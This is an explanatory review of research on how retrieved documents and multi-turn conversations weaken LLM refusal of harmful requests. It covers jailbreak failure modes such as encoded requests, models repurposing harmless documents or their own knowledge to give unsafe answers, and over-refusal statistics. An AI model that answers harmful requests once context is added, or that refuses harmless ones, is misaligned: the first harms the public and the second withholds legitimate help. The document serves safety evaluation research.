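# Retrieval-augmented and multi-turn formats and the refusal of harmful requests

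## What does refusal training teach, and what do these formats change?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, on instructions and good answers. Part of this fine-tuning, usually called *refusal training*, teaches the model to decline requests for help with crime, weapons, malicious software, harassment and other harm. Developers and researchers have mostly tested the result with short, direct questions.

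In actual use, many products fetch documents and put them in front of the model before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Conversations also run over several turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. A model that declines a harmful request sent alone might not decline it in these two settings. Whether it does depends first on what refusal training has taught it.

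### How developers train refusal

Refusal training usually begins with supervised examples. Developers collect harmful requests, write or generate a refusal for each, and adjust the model's weights until the refusal becomes the likely continuation. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from an open safety-tuning dataset and found that most of the refusals opened with a stock refusing phrase and then gave a reason.

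Many developers next use preference learning, which trains the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Some then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and a scoring system rewards the good ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's version. For each safety-related prompt, OpenAI attaches the relevant written policy, records a reasoning model's responses, and discards the unsafe ones. It then trains on the remaining responses with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to respond this way without seeing the policy. The reinforcement stage previously rewarded a model for correctly refusing. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one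 for helpfulness, so a clearly unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured safety after each training stage of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0%. The rate rose again after preference tuning, and was 3.9% in the final model, after reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, it rose from 4.8% after the supervised stage to 9.8% in the final model. Nearly all of the safety gain therefore came during supervised fine-tuning, although that stage included much more than refusals, and later training reversed some of the gain.

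### The examples decide the lesson

In its plain form, this procedure trains the model on examples without defining harm. The model can fit those examples by learning whatever features separate the refused prompts from the answered ones, and some of those features are unrelated to harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, to harmless parts of harmful training prompts that the model has learned to treat as cues for refusal. Words such as "inject" and "drop" are risky in one context and ordinary database vocabulary in another.

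The opposite error occurs when a harmful request lacks the cue. Yuan and colleagues show two prompts that ask o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse, for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. The model refused the prompt whose wording hinted at bad intent and answered the other in full. This is a single example, but it comes from OpenAI, and Yuan and colleagues argue more generally that a refusal boundary based on the intent a prompt displays is brittle.

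Larger measurements point the same way, with exceptions. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen 3.5 model on refusals from five domains. The tuned model complied with almost no requests on SORRY-Bench, even across 19 kinds of linguistic variation, but it was much less safe than the untuned model on adversarial prompts from outside the five domains. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested 200 harmful requests in English and in translated variants. Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to none of the English requests and to 13.7% of the translated variants, though the variants also swap in other harmful terms, so language is not the only difference. Unfamiliar input does not always cause failure, however. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed at or below 0.5% in both conditions, and Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, did better after translation.

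Refusal can also change when the request stays the same. Latif and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3 models, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Unsafe answers rose at all four model sizes, although the weights were unchanged. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters, for instance, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion.

All this depends on the *safety-training distribution*, the range of inputs on which developers taught a model to refuse.

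### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Later work builds on the account Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave in *Jailbroken*. They asked why GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023 that are now outdated, still produced harmful answers after extensive safety training. They proposed two failure modes.

*Competing objectives* arise because a model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt can make these goals conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction the model has been strongly trained to follow. In one of their tests, adding instructions about the form of the reply led GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 25% of 32 harmful prompts. With the opposite instructions, it gave none.

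*Mismatched generalisation* is a failure in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input but its refusal training does not. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training, so a model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. The evidence came from encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read them, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the prompts, compared with 3% when the same prompts were in plain words. Because the failure requires both the ability and the gap in refusal training, Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix it and might make it worse.

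There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack on it failed, but it also over-refused, rejecting a harmless request in the same format. The training did not extend to encoded requests, which still worked on 38% of the prompts.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect because they could not inspect how proprietary models were trained. They listed multi-round interaction as an open question and did not test retrieval.

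### What retrieval and conversation put into the input

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, give a compact description of a RAG pipeline, which runs as follows.

1. The operator divides a collection of texts, the corpus, into passages. An and colleagues used English Wikipedia, which came to about 20.5 million paragraphs.
2. The user asks a question, *q*. A search component, the retriever, ranks the passages by relevance to *q* and returns the best few, *D*. Their retriever was BM25, a standard method that compares the words of the question with the words of each passage, and it returned five.
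3. A template joins an instruction *i*, the documents *D* and the question *q* into one input.
4. The language model *G* reads that input and generates the response *r*.

In symbols, with + for the joining of texts:

r = G(i + D + q)

Without retrieval the same model computes

r = G(i′ + q)

In the plain setting, the instruction i′ amounts to "answer the question", whereas i tells the model to answer from the documents. The two settings therefore differ in both the documents and the task, and either could cause a difference in refusal.

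A conversation has its own form. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the user's messages and r₁, r₂ for the model's replies. The reply at turn *t* is then

rₜ = G(i′ + u₁ + r₁ + u₂ + r₂ + … + uₜ)

A single question contains only the first two terms. The remaining terms are the earlier user messages and the model's own earlier replies, which the model receives again as input. If those replies were helpful, the next request follows a record of helpfulness. The last message can also depend on what came before ("now shorten it") and mean very little by itself. In a scripted conversation, the tester fixes the user's messages in advance, while in an adaptive one, the tester chooses each message based on the model's replies.

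*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversational ability, uses harmless test conversations that run to eight user messages and at most about 4,700 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one.

Now take one harmful request, for malicious software, and follow it through the three formats.

| | Single question | With retrieved documents | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
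| Length | A sentence or two | The same sentences plus several paragraphs | Grows with every message and reply |
| Task instruction | Answer the question | Answer the question from these documents | Continue the conversation; each message can set its own small task |
| Surrounding topic | None | For example, encyclopedia text about well-known malware | Whatever the earlier turns discussed, partly in the model's own words |
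| Where the intent is visible | In the question | In the question, after a stretch of factual prose | Possibly spread over several messages and absent from the last |

The bottom row shows a sharp difference between the two formats. In the RAG version, the harmful sentence is unchanged word for word, so a model that answers it does so even though nothing was concealed. In a conversation, the intent may be hard to see at any one point, so a failure to refuse could mean that the model didn't notice it. The requirement that a model treat equivalent requests alike, whatever their form, can be stated formally, but it is easier to apply to retrieval than to a conversation in which the request takes shape gradually.

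### The distribution-shift hypothesis

The second failure mode suggests a hypothesis about these formats. Developers taught refusal mostly on short, direct questions, so inputs with retrieved documents or a long conversation history lie outside the safety-training distribution. These inputs are still well within the range where the model can follow instructions, but refusal carries over only in part, so the model answers requests it would otherwise have declined. For retrieval, An and colleagues similarly suspect that the instruction to synthesise material from source documents "does not match the safety training".

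They also suspect that the model prioritizes helpfulness over safety once it has relevant context, which is closer to competing objectives. Both failure modes would weaken refusal under RAG, so a drop in refusal alone is not enough to distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires experiments that change one row of the table at a time.

Public information about training data is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it. Graf and colleagues say that open training recipes consist primarily of single-turn data. The *Olmo 3* report (2025) describes training the model to use retrieval on 22,600 recorded interactions over scientific literature and 6,600 over web search, all with a single user turn and questions about papers or general facts. The developers extended an ability to a new format, but this does not show how far refusal carried over to it. They also added multi-turn examples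 to preference tuning to improve interactivity.

The hypothesis assumes that ability carries over intact to these formats, which is less certain than it seems. Graf and colleagues compared each model's final reply in a conversation with its own reply to the same question asked alone. A score below 50% means that the reply in conversation tended to be worse. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6% and Olmo 3.1 32B only 34.0%. Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations to the fine-tuning of a smaller Olmo model raised its score from 30.1% to 42.9%. These results are for harmless chat, but if a longer context also degrades ordinary competence, weaker refusal there need not be a failing specific to safety training.

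For most commercial models, outsiders cannot check whether these formats fall outside the distribution of the safety training data, because developers do not publish all of that data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that training data is among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Researchers therefore usually infer that a format is unfamiliar from the model's behaviour, which is circular if their only evidence is that the model failed to refuse. The inference can also go out of date, since a developer may have added refusal examples with documents or long conversations without announcing it. The output-based training that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5 should, if it works as intended, make a model depend less on how a request looks.

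### How studies count refusals

A *refusal* is a reply that declines the request. Identifying one requires reading the whole reply, since a reply can announce a refusal and then help anyway. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, notes that what models claim to be doing often differs from what they do. Because studies produce thousands of replies, researchers usually use a *judge model*, a second model that labels each reply as safe, unsafe or refusing. Wei and colleagues labelled theirs by hand.

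The *unsafe-response rate* is the share of replies to harmful requests that a judge marks as unsafe. If a study puts *n* requests to a model and draws *K* replies to each, and h is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 otherwise, the rate is

U = (1 / nK) · Σ h

with the sum running over all nK replies. Latif and colleagues stress that the number belongs to a particular judge, set of prompts and way of running the model, and that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable. For reasoning models it matters too whether the judge sees only the final answer or also the written reasoning, which can contain the harmful material even when the answer declines.

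*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the tester obtained harmful content. The choice of unit can greatly change the result. An and colleagues ran adversarial attacks five times on each of 50 requests and reported both the share of the 250 attempts that succeeded and the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. If exactly one of the five attempts had succeeded on every request, the first figure would be 20% and the second 100%. Neuwinger and colleagues test one reply per prompt and use the same term for the share of harmful prompts that receive an unsafe answer, which is the same measure as an unsafe-response rate.

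A model can also achieve a low rate of compliance with harmful requests by refusing everything, so careful studies report over-refusal as well. GPT-OSS-20B refused nearly all of Neuwinger and colleagues' harmful requests, but it also refused 31.8% of the matched harmless ones. That figure may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

### Unwilling or unable

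These counts don't show why a model declined. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts the refusals in public training datasets into those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not. Developers train models to give both kinds. The synthetic tool-use data for *Olmo 3*, for example, include refusals of the first kind, where the model lacks adequate information or tools.

The two kinds of refusal are also similar inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 213 sets of four matched prompts: one the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. For each kind, they computed the average difference in the model's internal activations between refused and answered prompts, which is called a *refusal direction*. In six models built on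 2024 releases, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, where 1 means identical. They were not interchangeable, however. A simple classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals.

The distinction matters most under retrieval, where "the documents do not contain the answer" is a good reply to a harmless question and looks like a safe reply to a harmful one. An and colleagues found that Gemma-7B, a 2024 model, appeared safe both with and without documents. When they then gave it 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, it declined 22.2% of them, often with the incorrect reply that the documents held nothing relevant. None of the other ten models declined more than 4.7%. Much of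 Gemma-7B's apparent safety under retrieval came from reading the documents poorly, and a more capable model in the same pipeline would not have that protection.

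## Do models refuse less when documents are retrieved?

The main evidence that retrieval weakens safety comes from An and colleagues at Bloomberg, the University of Maryland and Johns Hopkins University. They compared eleven models with and without retrieved documents and found that most were less safe with them, including one that was almost perfectly safe without them. The figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, which are now outdated.

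### The same questions, with and without documents

An and colleagues asked a model each of 5,592 harmful questions twice, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for that question.

BM25 gives each passage D a score for the question q, which is a sum over the words w of the question:

score(D, q) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, D) · (k + 1) / ( f(w, D) + k · (1 − b + b · |D| / L) )

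Here f(w, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |D| is the length of the passage and L is the average length in the corpus. The constants k and b are settings, with k usually between 1.2 and 2 and b usually 0.75. The first factor, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

IDF(w) = ln( (N − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5) + 1 )

where N is the number of passages and n(w) is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 20.5 million paragraphs, a word found in 1,000 of them has a weight of about 9.9, while a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. Repetition counts for less and less. With k at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its weight by 1, three occurrences by about 1.6, and no number of occurrences by more than 2.2.

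BM25 therefore finds paragraphs that share the question's rare words, and the user's purpose affects the ranking only through those words. If the question is about making malicious software, BM25 retrieves paragraphs about malicious software, whether they define it, recount its history or explain how to remove it. Most of this text is harmless but closely related to the harmful request.

The judge model was Llama Guard 2, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. An and colleagues also labelled the retrieved documents, which allows a comparison of three conditions: no documents, a safe set of documents and an unsafe set. The measure throughout is the unsafe-response rate.

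The rate of unsafe responses measures refusals only indirectly, because a reply can be safe without being a refusal. It can discuss the subject in general terms, for example, or explain how to protect against the crime. A rise in the rate does show that the model answered more questions it should have refused, but the remaining responses weren't necessarily refusals.

### Eight models changed and three did not

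Adding documents markedly changed the safety of eight of the eleven models, generally for the worse. Llama-3-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, went from 0.3% unsafe responses to 9.2%. With one response to each question, that is an increase from about 17 unsafe responses to about 510. Chance can't explain this difference, because with so many questions the sampling error on the higher figure is less than one percentage point either way.

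A developer who tested Llama-3-8B only with direct questions would have seen about three failures in a thousand, and would have had little reason to expect more than ninety in a thousand after connecting it to an encyclopedia. Safety without retrieval still carried some information, since An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without documents was likely to be the safest with them. But knowing how the models rank is little help in predicting how much less safe each one will become with retrieval.

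Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, is one of the three exceptions. It stayed safe with and without retrieved documents, so retrieval does not inevitably weaken a model. Zephyr, another exception, is an open model with little safety training. It was already unsafe without documents, so retrieval could not make it refuse much less.

Gemma-7B, from Google, failed on harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, which suggests that it looked safe with documents partly because it read them poorly. These failures can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers this weakness blocked, because the text retrieved for most harmful questions was itself harmless. If another model looks safe under retrieval but also fails on such harmless questions, its low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence of good refusal training.

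### Most unsafe responses followed safe documents

One possible explanation for the increase is that the retriever found harmful information in Wikipedia. We can check this for Llama-3-8B using the document labels. Of the document sets, 94.7% were labeled safe and 5.3% unsafe. The model gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of the questions with safe sets and 31.5% of those with unsafe sets.

The overall rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by how often each kind of set occurred:

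P(unsafe response) = P(safe set) · P(unsafe response | safe set) + P(unsafe set) · P(unsafe response | unsafe set)

= 0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315

= 0.0748 + 0.0167

= 0.0915

This agrees with the reported 9.2%, since the inputs are rounded. In numbers of questions, the result looks like this.

| Document set | Questions | Unsafe-response rate | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | about 5,300 | 7.9% | about 420 |
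| Unsafe | about 300 | 31.5% | about 90 |
| All | 5,592 | 9.2% | about 510 |

The share of unsafe responses that followed safe documents is the first term divided by the total:

P(safe set | unsafe response) = 0.0748 / 0.0915 ≈ 0.82

About 82% of the unsafe responses followed documents that contained nothing unsafe. A question was four times as likely to get an unsafe response when the documents were unsafe, but unsafe documents were rare.

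So even if an operator removed every unsafe set from the corpus, and the model then treated the affected questions as it treated the others, the rate would only fall from 9.2% to 7.9%, which is still about 26 times the rate without retrieval.

Differences between the questions cannot be the main reason Llama-3-8B gave more unsafe responses to those with safe documents. Without retrieval, it gave only about 17 unsafe responses in total. Even if all 17 were to questions later paired with safe documents, the unsafe response rate for those questions would have been 0.32% without retrieval, compared with 7.9% with the documents.

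The contrast between 7.9% and 31.5% is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect the questions themselves. BM25 chose documents by matching them to the questions, so the questions that retrieved unsafe paragraphs may have been more specific, or about subjects on which the model was already weaker. Retrieval still raised the rate of unsafe responses to these questions, since their starting rate would have been nearly 6% even if all 17 of the original unsafe responses had fallen in this group. The group has only about 300 cases, so the 31.5% figure has a sampling error of about five percentage points either way.

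An and colleagues compared one document with several and found that one was enough to change a model's behaviour, so the effect does not require a long input. Adding documents makes the input longer, and each extra paragraph is also another chance to include something harmful. If a set of five paragraphs counts as unsafe whenever any one of them is, and the paragraphs are independent, then a 5.3% rate for sets corresponds to about 1.1% for single paragraphs. If the rate is higher with five documents, the longer input and the extra chances to include something harmful are both possible causes.

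Similar behaviour appears in guardrails, separate models that screen another model's inputs or replies. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on harmful questions with between one and ten retrieved documents. The first document changed a substantial number of verdicts, and further documents changed few more. This is only indirect support because guardrails classify text and don't answer questions, but they too are language models with safety training.

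### What the unsafe answers contained

The increase involved more than one kind of harm. An and colleagues divided the questions into 16 risk categories, and Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses were spread across them. A single category is unlikely to account for all 510 unsafe responses, because a category of average size would hold only about 350 questions.

Retrieval also changed the models' safety profiles, or which categories they were weak in. A developer therefore can't estimate the results with retrieval by applying one factor to all the results of a test without documents. A category that looked safe in that test might need attention after retrieval, and the developer may not be able to tell which one from the earlier results.

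An and colleagues read samples of the responses to see how harmless documents could lead to harmful answers. They describe two behaviours.

In the first case, the model took facts from harmless documents and used them to serve the user's harmful aim. As a hypothetical example, a paragraph about how banks recognise forged cheques is written to help prevent fraud, but a forger could use it to learn what to get right. The paragraph is safe by any ordinary standard, and the harm arises when the model applies it to the user's question.

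In the second case, the documents did not contain the harmful answer, and the model supplied it from what it had learned in pretraining. It failed both to refuse the question and to follow its instructions to answer from the documents. The model therefore already had the harmful knowledge, but had mostly declined to give it when it had no documents.

If the model mainly repurposed the documents, their content would matter a great deal even when they were safe, and an operator might reduce the harm by choosing a corpus with less usable detail. If the model mostly drew on its own knowledge, the documents would provide a setting in which it no longer refused, and a different corpus on the same subjects might make little difference. Samples show that both behaviours occur, but they give no reliable estimate of how common each one is. An and colleagues suspect that relevant context makes the model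 put helpfulness first, which is consistent with both behaviours. Other researchers have since tested similar explanations.

Adversarial prompts that An and colleagues had optimised against models without retrieval mostly failed once documents were added. A change of format can therefore disrupt an attack as well as a refusal.

### How much depends on the judge

All the main rates depend on one judge model, Llama Guard 2, which agreed with the judge from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, 85% of the time. The two judges disagreed on the other 15% of cases, which is more than the increase of 8.9 percentage points for Llama-3-8B.

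The comparison is more reliable than this suggests, because the same judge labelled the responses in both settings. A judge that labelled too many responses unsafe in general would have raised both figures, but this one marked only 0.3% of Llama-3-8B's responses as unsafe without retrieval. Even if all of those labels were wrong, its false alarm rate on that kind of response was at most 0.3%.

The judge could still distort the result if it makes different errors on different kinds of text. Responses without retrieval are often short refusals, which are easy to label, while those with retrieval are more likely to contain factual prose about weapons, drugs or fraud, some of which a judge might mistake for help. Llama Guard 2 had a known problem with false alarms. According to the model card in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Llama Guard 3 had a lower false-positive rate than Llama Guard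 2 on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. Some of the 9.2% may therefore be harmless text on an unpleasant subject.

Documents can also affect the judge itself. She and colleagues took responses written under retrieval and asked each guardrail for two verdicts on the same response. For one verdict the guardrail saw only the question and the response, and for the other it also saw the five retrieved documents. If g is the verdict, x the question, x′ the question with its documents and y the response, the verdict flips when

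g(x, y) ≠ g(x′, y)

Verdicts changed in an average of 8.4% of cases across the five guardrails, which included Llama Guard 2, with rates for individual guardrails ranging from 5% to 15%. In a manual check of 150 changed verdicts, 64% had gone from right to wrong, often because the guardrail now missed harmful content that it had caught before.

A judge that reads the documents would therefore probably undercount unsafe responses, while a judge prone to false alarms would overcount them, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The 9.2% is best read as approximate, and small differences between models in this experiment deserve little weight.

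*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a different judge, Prometheus, to measure refusals directly and found a change in the same direction. Prometheus's refusal labels had a kappa of 0.79 against human experts' labels, where kappa is agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of harmful requests, five models refused 95% to 98% of the time without retrieval and 68% to 86% when they could search Wikipedia. Refusals also fell in all five models on a second set. The models controlled their own searches, whereas An and colleagues used a fixed pipeline, but the finding doesn't depend on Llama Guard 2.

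### When is a document safe?

The claim that most failures followed safe documents needs reliable labels for the documents as well as the responses. Documents are harder to label. A judge can check whether a response helps with the request it answers, but an encyclopedia paragraph wasn't written to answer a particular request. A description of a poison's effects is useful to both a doctor and a poisoner, and whether it counts as unsafe depends on whether the judge considers it alone or together with the question that retrieved it.

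An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only when two judges agreed, and they corrected false alarms by hand. This made them unlikely to label harmless text unsafe, but one lenient judge was enough to make a harmful paragraph count as safe, so the 94.7% could be too high. The definition of a safe document is also unsettled, since She and colleagues, who retrieved documents in nearly the same way, treated all Wikipedia paragraphs as benign.

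It is possible to estimate how bad the labels would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose that truly safe documents had no effect at all, so that the model kept its original rate of 0.3% with them, and that unsafe documents always produced the rate of 31.5%. To reach the observed 7.9%, a fraction m of the sets labelled safe would have to be unsafe, where

0.3 × (1 − m) + 31.5 × m = 7.9

This gives m ≈ 0.24, so almost a quarter of the sets labelled safe, or about 1,300, would have to be unsafe. The judges found roughly 300 unsafe sets, so they would have missed about four out of every five. That seems unlikely if "unsafe" means that a paragraph openly contains harmful material. It is more plausible if "unsafe" means any paragraph from which a determined person could learn something useful, but by that definition a large part of an ordinary encyclopedia is unsafe.

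### One retriever and one corpus

BM25 matches words. Many current products instead use dense retrievers, which turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compare those, so they can find relevant passages that use different vocabulary. She and colleagues repeated their guardrail experiment with a dense retriever called Contriever. Most guardrails changed their verdicts less often than with BM25, but a substantial number of changes remained. An and colleagues' experiment can't show whether answering models behave the same way, but if they do, the choice of retriever would change the size of the effect without removing it.

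Wikipedia is also an unusually favourable corpus because volunteers edit it and it explains subjects more often than it gives instructions. A company's internal files or the open web could contain much more harmful material, or almost none. If half of the document sets were unsafe and Llama-3-8B's rates stayed at 7.9% and 31.5%, its overall rate would be 19.7%. Those rates would probably change, though, because an unsafe paragraph on Wikipedia is likely to be milder than an unsafe page from a forum devoted to the subject.

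Adding retrieval changed the instruction as well as the documents, and BM25 made every set of documents relevant to its question. The comparison therefore shows what happens when an operator installs the whole pipeline, which is what a developer most needs to know. But even with a different judge or corpus, it couldn't separate the effects of a new task, a longer input, a related subject and an available answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a benchmark that controls which documents the model receives, partly supports An and colleagues, though its safety judges agreed only moderately with one another.

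## Does it matter whether the documents contain the harmful answer?

Indira Saravanan and Fraser, at the University of Ottawa, built RAG-Safety-Bench to separate three possible causes that An and colleagues' experiment did not distinguish: a harmful answer in the documents, a subject shared by the documents and the question, and the mere presence of documents. They chose the documents for each question themselves instead of using a retriever.

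In all five models tested, documents containing the harmful answer led to the highest rate of unsafe responses. Documents on the same subject without the answer clearly raised the rate in only one model, and unrelated documents led to the lowest rate.

### How the benchmark separates the causes

For each of 20 kinds of harm, Indira Saravanan and Fraser picked Wikipedia categories likely to contain usable detail. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to write questions that a malicious user might ask and that an article in those categories would help to answer. Each question came with a document containing its answer and with a short summary of what a harmful response would include. Of the 987 questions, 304 were about explosives and 7 about radiological weapons, so the experiment used a balanced subset of 346, with at most 20 for each kind of harm.

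Each model answered every question under four conditions:

- **No documents.** The instruction told the model to use only its own knowledge.
- **Answer-bearing.** The model received one document, the article behind the question.
- **On-topic.** It received, almost always, three articles on the same subject that did not contain the answer.
- **Random.** It received, usually, three articles on unrelated harmless subjects, such as gardening or birds.

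In the last three conditions, the instruction told the model to use only the documents. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, checked the documents. A question was kept only if its answer-bearing article contained at least part of the answer and its on-topic articles did not answer it. The answer-bearing articles fully answered 58% of these questions and partly answered the other 42%.

Let N, R, T and A be a model's rate of harmful answers with no documents, random documents, on-topic documents and answer-bearing documents. The total effect of an answer-bearing document is then the sum of three steps:

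A − N = (R − N) + (T − R) + (A − T)

R − N is the effect of adding documents and telling the model to rely on them. T − R is the effect of the documents' subject, and A − T is the effect of having the answer available.

The steps do not fully isolate single factors. A − T also includes the change from three documents to one. T − R may include a difference in length, since in the sample record that Indira Saravanan and Fraser print, the on-topic articles total about 34,000 characters and the random ones about 8,000. R − N combines the effect of adding documents with that of a new instruction, and the instruction matters a great deal.

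All five models are small and open. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-4-14B are from 2024, so their results are now dated, while Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-8B are from 2025. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because asking the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

### The answer makes the largest difference

The benchmark has two measures. *Accuracy* is the share of responses that Claude Opus 4.7 labels as conveying the harmful content in the reference summary. One specific fact or workable method from the summary is enough. *Judged harmfulness* is the share of responses that at least two of three judge models label unsafe. The table gives accuracy, with accuracy on harmless questions for comparison.

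| Model | Harmless questions, answer-bearing | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, answer-bearing | Harmful, on-topic | Harmful, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

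For Llama-3.1-8B, adding unrelated documents lowers accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, then switching to documents on the right subject raises it by 4.0, and finally including the answer raises it by 37.0. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the same steps change accuracy by −13.6, +15.0 and +65.6 points. In the other three models, accuracy also falls at the first step, rises somewhat at the second and rises by far the most at the third.

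The accuracy labels are good enough to support this. Two human annotators agreed with them on 95 and 96 of 100 examples. Claude Opus 4.7 returned no label for 5% of the 6,920 responses, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted these as inaccurate. Even if every missing label belonged to an accurate response in the on-topic condition, average accuracy there would rise only from 12% to about 32%, compared with 66% for documents that contained the answer. But missing labels could hide a smaller difference, such as the one between on-topic documents and no documents.

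The harmless questions, which help to interpret the results for the harmful ones, come from MIRAGE, a benchmark of how well models use retrieved text. All five models answered more than 80% of them correctly when the document contained the answer, so none looks safe merely because it reads documents badly, as seemed to be the case for Gemma-7B in An and colleagues' experiment. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B conveyed the answer about half as often for harmful questions as for harmless ones, which suggests that their safety training still had a substantial effect. Qwen-2.5-7B and Ministral-3-8B conveyed it at least as often for harmful questions. The scoring differs between the two sets, so small gaps mean little, but these two models showed hardly any sign of resistance.

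Accuracy can rise without refusal weakening, because a model that is willing to answer but doesn't know the answer will score as inaccurate without documents and as accurate once it has the article. Some of the increase is therefore new ability, and this share was probably largest for technical subjects. Judged harmfulness also rose most for explosives, drugs, chemical and radiological weapons, assault, terrorism and cyberattacks. But Ministral-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B also gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm, where missing technical knowledge is a less convincing explanation.

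The answer-bearing condition is also close to a worst case, because the model receives only the right article. On MIRAGE's harmless questions, accuracy fell to between 20% and 33% when distracting documents accompanied the useful ones. If the same holds for harmful questions, a real retriever that finds one useful article among several useless ones would cause less harm than the answer-bearing results suggest.

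Independent evidence supports the effect of text that contains the harmful answer. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) gave retrieved passages to three models from 2023 and 2024. One of the three, Mistral-7B, had written most of the passages to fulfil harmful requests. With ten retrieved passages, Llama Guard flagged 67.1% of Llama-3-8B's responses. An and colleagues' figure for the same model with unsafe Wikipedia paragraphs was 31.5%. The two studies used different questions and judges, but a passage written to fulfil a harmful request would plausibly lead to more harmful responses than an encyclopedia paragraph.

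### On-topic documents had a clear effect in one model

On-topic documents clearly made responses more harmful only in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Phi-4-14B, judged harmfulness was slightly higher with on-topic documents than with no documents, though still very low. In Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, it was about the same or lower.

Qwen's responses to a question about using a chemical weapon show how this can happen. Without documents, the model refused. With on-topic documents, it said that they did not contain the details, then offered its own advice. With random documents, it also said that they did not contain the answer, but added nothing. An and colleagues had described the same behaviour.

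Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, however, rising from 15.9% with no documents to 17.3% with on-topic ones, a difference of about five responses out of 346. Judged harmfulness rose more clearly, so the additional unsafe responses probably contained harmful material other than the answer in the reference summary. These responses could still be dangerous, or they could be vague or wrong, and we can't tell which from either measure.

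The comparison with no documents may also understate the influence of the documents' subject. Without documents, a model may use everything it knows. With on-topic documents, it is instructed to use only those, and they do not contain the answer. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would score close to zero, as all five nearly did with random documents. With on-topic documents they scored between 4.3% and 18.8%, and every model gave more accurate harmful answers than it did with random ones. Related text might prompt a model to recall what it knows, or the check by GPT-4.1-mini might have missed some partial answers in the documents.

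### Refusing because the request is harmful, or because there is nothing to report

The models gave the fewest unsafe responses when the documents were random. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that a long input alone does not make a model unsafe. But the models could easily decline these requests by pointing out that articles about gardening don't answer the question.

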